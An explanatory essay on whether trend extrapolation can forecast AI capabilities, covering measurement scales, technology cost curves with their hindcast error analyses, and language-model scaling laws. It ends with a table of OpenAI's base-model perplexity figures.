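# Can trend extrapolation forecast AI capabilities when it is unclear what is being measured?

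## What a trend forecast assumes

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. It is one of the main ways to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. The others are expert surveys, prediction markets, and models based on the supply of computing power, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the human team checked it. Much of the data comes from the research groups Epoch AI, which tracks computing power and test results, and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can finish on their own.

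Trend extrapolation is appealing because it starts from observations and has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A chip-maker who extends that curve is forecasting the quantity they want to know about, but a government that looks at a curve of scores on coding problems wants to know something else, perhaps when software can replace programmers, and no one has a direct measurement of that.

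### From measurements to a date

A trend forecast takes six steps. First, the forecaster chooses a measure, which is the number actually recorded, such as the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Second, they gather observations, typically one for each leading AI model, with its release date. Third, they choose a curve shape, which could be a straight line, an exponential, something faster than an exponential, or an S-shaped curve that flattens out. Fourth, they fit the curve by finding the version of that shape that passes closest to the observations. Fifth, they pick a threshold, the value of the measure at which the event is supposed to happen. Finally, they solve for the date when the curve reaches that threshold.

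For exponential growth the last step is short. If a measure now stands at M₀ and doubles every D months, its value after t months is M₀ × 2^(t/D). Set that equal to the threshold, take logarithms to base 2, and the result is:

date = today + doubling time × log2(threshold / current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose that AI systems can now finish tasks that take a skilled person 5 hours, that this figure doubles every 6 months, and that the forecaster wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, roughly a working month. The ratio of 160 to 5 is 32, which is five doublings, so the forecast date is 30 months away.

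An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, while an error in the threshold only adds to it. Five doublings take 20 months at 4 months each, but 40 months at 8 months each. If the forecaster should have set the threshold at tasks ten times as long, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months at 6 months each. People who expect exponential growth therefore often dismiss arguments over exactly where the threshold lies. This is justified only as long as growth stays exponential, because on a linear trend a threshold ten times as high takes about ten times as long to reach.

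Sarma and colleagues give a real example of the same sensitivity. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI systems would reach week-long projects in the late 2020s. At the faster recent rate, they would reach them as early as late 2026 or early 2027.

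### The measure and the target quantity

The formula moves a number forward in time, and nothing in it refers to intelligence, jobs or research. The forecaster wants to know about the target quantity, such as the ability to do AI research unaided. The link is the relation between the measure and the target quantity. People sometimes know what the link is, but in AI they mostly assume it.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on why AI progress lacks a good scale, divides the link into two steps. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, and the second goes from the thing measured to what one actually cares about. Suppose one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. The first step goes from their scores to their skill at answering questions of this kind, and it depends on the test's reliability, since ten questions leave plenty of room for luck.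 The second goes from that skill to being good at mathematics. Even if both steps are quite imprecise, the person with 6 is still probably the better mathematician. But it doesn't follow that this person is 50% better or, if a third person got 3, that the gap between 4 and 6 is twice the gap between 3 and 4 in any sense that matters outside the test.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Sarma and colleagues list it among the known problems of AI benchmarks, along with contamination, where test questions turn up in a model's training data, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Goodhart's law is a particular problem for extrapolation because a link between score and capability that held while nobody was optimising for the score may weaken during the years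 the forecast covers.

Some measures closely track the ability we care about. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter, and Lewis accepts doing arithmetic on running speed. Speed also helps in football, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. For AI, most of the value could lie at either end of the scale. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is about as useless as one that manages 90%, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. With scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and improving on it is a bonus. A rise in score from zero to 5% would therefore mean a great deal for scientific breakthroughs but almost nothing for an autopilot.

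Forecasters also differ over what they are predicting, often without noticing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it) from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

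### When the size of a step means something

Whether the slope of a trend means anything depends on the type of scale used to measure it. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, ranks things without showing how far apart they are. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts, so rates of change are meaningful. A ratio scale, such as length or Kelvin temperature, also has a true zero, which is needed to say that one amount is twice another. A change from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is not a doubling of temperature, since the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68.

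These categories come from a 1946 article in *Science* by the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, according to Queensborough Community College's *Levels of Measurement*. His fourth kind, the nominal scale, consists of labels such as the numbers on players' shirts. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of his table, which lists raw scores as ordinal, alongside mineral hardness, and standard scores (scores re-expressed as distance from the average) as interval, with a question mark. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use the scheme to decide which statistics are allowed ignore long-standing criticisms. The problem it raises for trend forecasts is one of arithmetic, though, and remains whichever side is right.

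Suppose a system's scores over four years are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring every score or taking its square root would keep the scores in the same order, so if they contain only ordinal information, all three versions describe what happened equally well.

| | Original score | Squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Year 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Year 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
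| Yearly steps | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 |
| Apparent trend | steady | speeding up | slowing down |
| Same threshold on each scale | 8 | 64 | 2.83 |
| Crossing, if the last step repeats | year 8 | year 10.9 | year 7.1 |

The forecast dates in the bottom row differ by almost four years, even though all three columns use the same performance threshold and the same rule for extending the trend. The scale on which progress seems to be speeding up gives the latest date, because a straight line drawn through an accelerating series falls behind it. A forecaster who knew the true curve could convert it from one scale to another and get the same date every time. The dates disagree because each forecast assumes that the trend has a simple shape on a scale that nobody had a particular reason to choose. Whether progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale as much as on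 AI.

The exponential formula requires even more, since it divides the threshold by the current value, and that ratio is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. A benchmark score meets this requirement as a count of tasks solved, since a model that solves 20% of the tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 10%. Lewis grants this but points out that hardly anyone cares about the count itself.

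*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the distortion to how people build benchmarks. Most are mixed collections of tasks scored by a rule such as "fraction completed", so whoever picks the tasks also decides, usually unintentionally, how many points each range of ability is worth. One example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that had 300 problems at the time. If a model's score rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill the model had lacked. The score would be the same either way, so someone has to look at the problems to tell which happened. For such benchmarks, the essay recommends ranking models and tracking milestones, and not extending trendlines at all.

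That is stricter than the argument supports. The argument shows that a scale could be badly warped, but Lewis admits he doesn't know how warped existing benchmarks are. He also exempts measures with more natural units, including METR's time horizon and the profits an AI agent earns, although he doubts that even the time horizon, or Epoch AI's index of general capability, has steps of equal size. And he allows that people can often do a little more than rank things, because they can compare gaps. For example, almost everyone would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Such judgements rule out some scales. Anyone confident that the step from year 3 to year 4 was a bigger advance than the step from year 1 to year 2 can rule out two of the three columns above, but that still doesn't give a date, because many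 accelerating scales remain.

### Five places where the date can go wrong

In the worked example, a starting value of 5 hours that doubles every 6 months reaches the 160-hour threshold in 30 months. The example shows how each kind of mistake changes that answer.

1. Noise. Single observations scatter around the trend. If the true current value is 4 hours instead of 5, the wait is 32 months.
2. The fitted rate. A few scattered points are compatible with a range of slopes. Doubling times between 4 and 8 months give waits between 20 and 40 months.
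3. The curve shape. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait falls to about 25 months. If growth continues in a straight line at today's pace, it is 22 years. If the curve is S-shaped and levels off at 100 hours, the date never comes, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.
4. The link. The measure reaches 160 hours on schedule and the event does not follow, or it happened long before. No term in the formula stands for this.
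5. The threshold. The link is sound, but the event needs 1,600 hours, which adds 20 months if growth is exponential and some 200 years if it is a straight line.

The threshold can change greatly depending on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are opinions, not extrapolations, and full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Still, the dates are 69 years apart for two events that a casual reader might think are the same.

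More data helps with noise and the fitted rate, less with the curve shape, and hardly at all with the link if the extra data is of the same kind. Sarma and colleagues count it as a strength of the method that several independent trend lines can corroborate one another, but this depends on the lines being independent. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three data points, because benchmark makers tend to choose similar things to test. The figure is a guess, but the worry is reasonable, and a flaw shared by all twenty could be mistaken for corroboration.

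The usual confidence interval around a trend line accounts for noise and for uncertainty in the fitted rate, but assumes that everything else in the forecast is right. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, puts such a forecast on the second of five levels of uncertainty, which statistics can describe adequately. On the third level, analysts can rank a few scenarios by likelihood, such as forecasts of air travel under three assumptions about economic growth. On the fourth, they can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, or cannot agree on a ranking. On the fifth, they know only that they do not know.

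The far end of this range is called deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as the situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to attach to its variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The third kind of uncertainty matters more for deciding what to do than for estimating a date. The first two apply fairly well to the curve shape, the link and the threshold in AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing, even when they agree on definitions.

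RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* concludes that planners should look for policies that hold up reasonably well across many futures, instead of predicting first and then acting. A forecaster can fairly reply that it is also possible to put probabilities on the curve shapes and average over them, which makes the assumptions visible. In the worked example, someone who gives even odds to the exponential and to the curve that levels off at 100 hours gets a 50% chance that AI reaches 160-hour tasks in 30 months and a 50% chance that it never does. The 30 months come from the data, but the 50% is the forecaster's own judgement, and the observations so far can do very little to correct it because they fit both curves.

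## Technology cost curves: extrapolation tested against the past

Costs are the easiest case for trend extrapolation because the quantity measured is the one being forecast. A utility that plans to buy solar panels in ten years wants to know their future price, and it can extrapolate from past prices. Researchers also have dozens of long price histories, so they can check how well extrapolation would have worked.

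### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law was originally about transistors, but researchers now use the name for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. If μ is −0.10, costs fall by just under 10% a year.

Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, ties cost to experience instead of the calendar:

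cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, the cost of the xth unit is Bx^(−w), where B is the cost of the first unit, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38, which means the price falls 23% per doubling. The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters for policy. Under Moore's law, costs fall at a fixed rate over time whatever anyone does, but under Wright's law, if production causes the fall, a government can speed it up by paying for more panels. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between production and cost is well established but the causation is not.

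Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts made from data up to a past date and checked against what followed. Wright's law did best, closely followed by Moore's law. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that they dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

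The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Cumulative production of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in price per doubling works out at about 11% a year. A plain exponential fitted to the price record gives the same rate. As long as production keeps growing at a steady rate, we cannot tell from the data which law is right.

Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts when growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible growth in production.

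### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is an average amount, μ, plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects because each year starts from the previous year's cost, whereas a fixed trend line assumes that cost will tend to return to the line.

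The forecaster takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the past m yearly changes. This can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, and if each has variance K², then τ years of them contribute τK² to the expected squared error. The estimated rate is also a little off. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year for τ years, which contributes τ²K²/m. Together:

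expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error here is the error in the natural logarithm of cost. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate K as well. When the error is divided by the estimated K, its expected square is (τ + τ²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 for long records.

The table shows the simpler formula's results for a technology as noisy as solar modules, with K = 0.15. A typical error of 2.3 means one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

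| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Uncertain rate, m = 5 | Uncertain rate, m = 33 | Typical error, m = 5 | Typical error, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, the two sources of error are equal. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the rate.

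Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula with hindcasts for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, after removing 13 of their original 66 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Each hindcast used only six years of data (m = 5) and extended up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

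The likely reason is that the shocks are correlated from year to year, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. Over long horizons, this carryover multiplies the squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). When θ is 0.63, the factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the observed ones at nearly every horizon.

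But they picked 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they averaged the estimates for individual technologies they got 0.25, which their tests rejected. So the error bars are reliable partly because they were fitted to thousands of the method's past errors. Someone with a single series and the simple formula would have drawn error bars that were too narrow, and would have had no good way to find out.

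Lafond and colleagues later extended the error formula to Wright's law and ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier set. The errors were again about as large as the theory predicts, which supports the general result. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though its hindcasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

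### From a price to a date

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. In the 33 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond used, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation (K) of 0.15. Extending that trend to 2023 gives a price of 30 cents, with about a two-thirds chance of a price between 15 and 63 cents once the autocorrelation of the changes (θ) is included. The actual price in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data was 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or a little less in 2013 dollars. The forecast was close, but this is only one technology, and it was already known for its steady trend.

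The date when a technology will reach a given cost is harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competing technology that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and does not get cheaper on average. Solar's cost has to fall by a factor of three to match it. If the natural logarithm of that cost falls by 0.10 a year, this takes ln(3)/0.10 ≈ 11 years, so the central forecast is 2024. The threshold is a price, so there is no need to argue about where it lies.

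Their formula also gives the chance that solar is cheaper than its competitor in any given year. If the competitor's price stays constant, that chance reaches 10% after about 5 years, 50% after about 11, and 90% after about 32. Even with three decades of data that directly measure the quantity of interest, and a tested error formula, the 80% range for when solar becomes cheaper runs from 2018 to 2045.

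The range is this wide because solar's yearly noise is one and a half times its yearly progress. Transistor costs fell much faster, by 0.50 a year in logarithms, and their yearly noise (K = 0.24) was only about half their yearly progress. For a transistor price that is also 11 years away on the central forecast, the same calculation gives an 80% range of roughly 8 to 15 years. Faster progress makes dates more precise if the noise doesn't grow in proportion. But Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be noisier, and for DNA sequencing, the fastest in their set, the yearly noise was about as large as the yearly progress.

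### Solar power and the official projections

These ranges are wide, but the alternatives did worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams running integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

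Over ten years, a cost that falls 2.6% a year drops by 23% in total, one that falls 6% a year drops by 46%, and one that falls 15% a year drops by 80%. Extending solar's long-run rate of roughly 10% a year would have given a 65% drop, which is also too small but much closer. Way and colleagues note that a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate for 2020 than any projection from these models or from the International Energy Agency.

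The modellers call their outputs projections to signal that they are not meant as forecasts. Many of the models used Wright's law too, but the modellers added limits on how fast solar could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Some limit is necessary, since otherwise the models show solar being built faster than is physically plausible, but nobody had good evidence for where to set it, and every choice pushed the projections toward less solar and higher costs.

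*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports a 2021 finding by Meng and colleagues that experience curves forecast energy costs more accurately than experts did when asked directly. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes what appears to be the same comparison, which covered six energy technologies, and adds that every method, including the curves, predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did. Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low for decades, by a factor of about three.

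### Wind power: a falling cost and a flat one

Wind power shows how a cost trend can mislead even when the data are good. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades.

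Suppose that the turbine and the rest each cost $700 per kilowatt, and that only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year, and someone extrapolating from that would expect it to keep falling at the same rate. But after 25 years the turbine costs about $250, the rest still costs $700, and the total is falling by only 1% a year. The total can never go below $700. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off in the same way. They forecast $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35.

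Four years earlier, Way and colleagues, including Farmer, had written that they knew of no empirical evidence for cost floors. The two positions are partly compatible, because the floors in the older models were guesses, while this one follows from measuring the parts of the cost separately. It still depends on a trend, since it assumes that the flat part stays flat. A forecaster who had only the total cost would have had trouble predicting the floor, because the sum of a falling part and a flat part looks much like an exponential for many years.

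Splitting a cost into parts also requires choices. *The structure of technological learning* reports that for electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), several defensible ways of setting up the learning model give materially different projections, even with the same assumed learning rate.

### How far the result carries over

The main weakness of the hindcasts is how their technologies were selected. The data come largely from published studies of experience curves, which tend to be about technologies that get cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias for this reason. Way and colleagues estimate that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

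Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. They excluded nuclear electricity and crude oil at this stage. A forecaster at the time could not have selected technologies this way. Farmer and Lafond found that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random, but both halves came from the same selected set.

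This matters less for someone who already has a strong trend and wants to know whether it will continue. The hindcasts are fairly encouraging on that question. Trends did break, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts, and longer records gave smaller errors, as they should if rates of progress are stable. There are signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead.

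But the records often cover only 15 or 20 years, so the longest forecasts could be tested on only a few technologies. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods. If so, Moore's law is a good approximation only over shorter periods.

The product being priced can also change over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same thing in 1980 and 2020, but a television or a transistor was not. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it kept a functional unit throughout. Farmer and Lafond accept that some of their units changed and argue that better data would only improve the forecasts. That is reasonable if the changes act like noise. But if televisions steadily improve while their price falls, the price trend understates progress, even if it forecasts prices accurately.

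Someone could apply the error formula to a series of AI benchmark scores and get a range for future scores, even though the scores have no stable unit. But the hindcasts tested only whether past costs predict future costs, not how scores relate to capabilities.

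## Scaling laws: the loss is predictable, the abilities less so

AI developers have one measure, the loss, that behaves about as regularly as the price of a solar panel. It measures how badly a language model predicts text, and developers can forecast it quite accurately before they train a large model. But people outside the field want to know what the model will be able to do, and hardly any of them are interested in its loss.

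### Loss and perplexity

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To measure the loss, researchers run the model on text it did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. It is 0 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model always gives it a probability of one half.

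Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Lower is better for both. The second model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

The loss falls mainly during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then use post-training to teach it skills such as following instructions or reasoning at length before it answers.

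### The scaling law

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text or the computing power. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the version that many researchers now use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from many smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

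If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term. The third term doesn't change, so a developer who only makes models bigger soon sees little improvement. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing power to make models bigger, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data together.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times the compute. If β is also 0.3, this halves all of the loss above E. When N and D grow together like this, the formula reduces to a single power law in compute, C:

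L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c does the job of E, and b is negative (about −0.15 in the example).

Like Wright's law, a scaling law contains no dates, so predicting when a model will reach a given loss also requires a forecast of how much compute developers will use. But developers predicting the loss of a model a thousand times larger have an easier job than someone forecasting the price of solar panels, because they can keep the training method fixed and run as many small experiments as the budget allows.

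### The GPT-4 prediction

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the compute formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It tested the forecast on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows it on a graph, but does not quantify the error.

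OpenAI then tried to forecast an ability, writing the short Python programs that the HumanEval problems ask for. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it also roughly followed a power law. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model is useful for programming.

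The company registered these forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one on the published graph, was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. The method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't forecast abilities that small models lack altogether.

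Extending even a clear trend could get the direction wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Outsiders also could not repeat OpenAI's forecasts, because the company kept GPT-4's size, data and compute secret.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller models lack. On some tasks, every model below a certain size scores about as well as chance, so there is no trend to extrapolate, but larger models do much better. If important abilities emerge this way, forecasters cannot predict them from experiments on small models.

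Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers measure performance. They blamed scoring rules that give no credit for partial progress, and tests with too few questions to detect rare successes.

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is correct. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never catches its own mistakes, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

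| Accuracy per step | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.85 | 19.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. Further up the table, where accuracy per step is lower, the same steady progress is almost invisible. At 0.60 per step, a model is more likely than not to get every question wrong on a 100-question test.

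This also affects forecast dates. If accuracy per step starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 a year, the model will answer half the questions correctly in about 2.7 years. A forecaster who sees only the share of correct answers and extends the first year's gain of 9 percentage points in a straight line will predict 4.4 years.

A jump produced by smooth progress may still be what matters. Someone who asks for a program wants all of it to work, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For these uses, 11% and 60% are the relevant scores, and the accuracy per step is useful only for forecasting them. To use it, a forecaster has to score the steps separately and know how many there are. If the task takes 20 steps rather than 10, a model with an accuracy of 0.95 per step gets only 36% of its answers right.

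Better scoring does not remove every jump either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later research in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), also concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

### Where the predictability goes

Schaeffer returned to the problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five families of models, with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores followed the compute used to train them.

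The researchers first measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice test compares the correct answer only with the other options. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only those options, the share of questions with a correlation that high dropped to 40%. It fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

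Forecasting the probability a model will give the correct option is not enough to predict its score, which also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and there are three wrong options. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If all 0.6 goes to one wrong option, the model picks that instead. Larger models tended to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, by amounts that varied enormously, and averaging over many questions does not cancel out this variation.

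Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives credit for coming close, but it did not restore the lost correlation. This limits the 2023 reply, because a smoother scoring rule may remove an apparent jump and still leave the score hard to predict. However, their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and they measured correlations, not forecast errors.

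### How often scores follow the loss

Researchers call tests of particular abilities downstream tasks, because they come after pretraining. Many have hoped that scores on these tasks would be linear in some simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. A developer could then forecast the loss from compute and the score from the loss.

Lourie and colleagues checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of many sizes. The simple relation held for 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply along an S-shaped curve.

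The results also depended on choices that look harmless. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text. When that text came from a collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on C4 that had the same loss. When the common text was computer code, the order reversed. On another test, CommonsenseQA, one research group's models followed a clean trend, while the trend for another group's models changed direction. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices, among other things.

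The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so it is a poor estimate of how often such laws hold in general. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make the laws more reliable, just as better techniques made training neural networks more reliable. Still, a forecaster can't assume that a law found for one task or in one laboratory will hold for another.

Some work published in 2026 does better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the records of earlier models. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped scaling curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were new to it. Both errors are small, but they are less impressive if the scores changed little over the forecast period.

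*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses benchmarks on which small models score near zero. The researchers give the models hints, which raise the scores enough to show a trend. They then fit accuracy as a function of the amount of help and the scale of the model, and use the result to forecast how a large model will do with no help. This partly solves the problem of emergence for existing benchmarks, but it can't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

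The loss can be a good guide to abilities when models have learned from the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes research in which such models had the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differed in size or design. When the training data differ, the relation can fail. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with nearly identical losses and substantially different scores. Veličković et al. (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, argue that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Post-training can also change scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

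### OpenAI's perplexity series

Over several years, a company changes both the training data and the post-training of its models. In November 2026, OpenAI nevertheless proposed the loss as a general measure of AI progress. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is again internal company code that the models did not see in training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

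The perplexities below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

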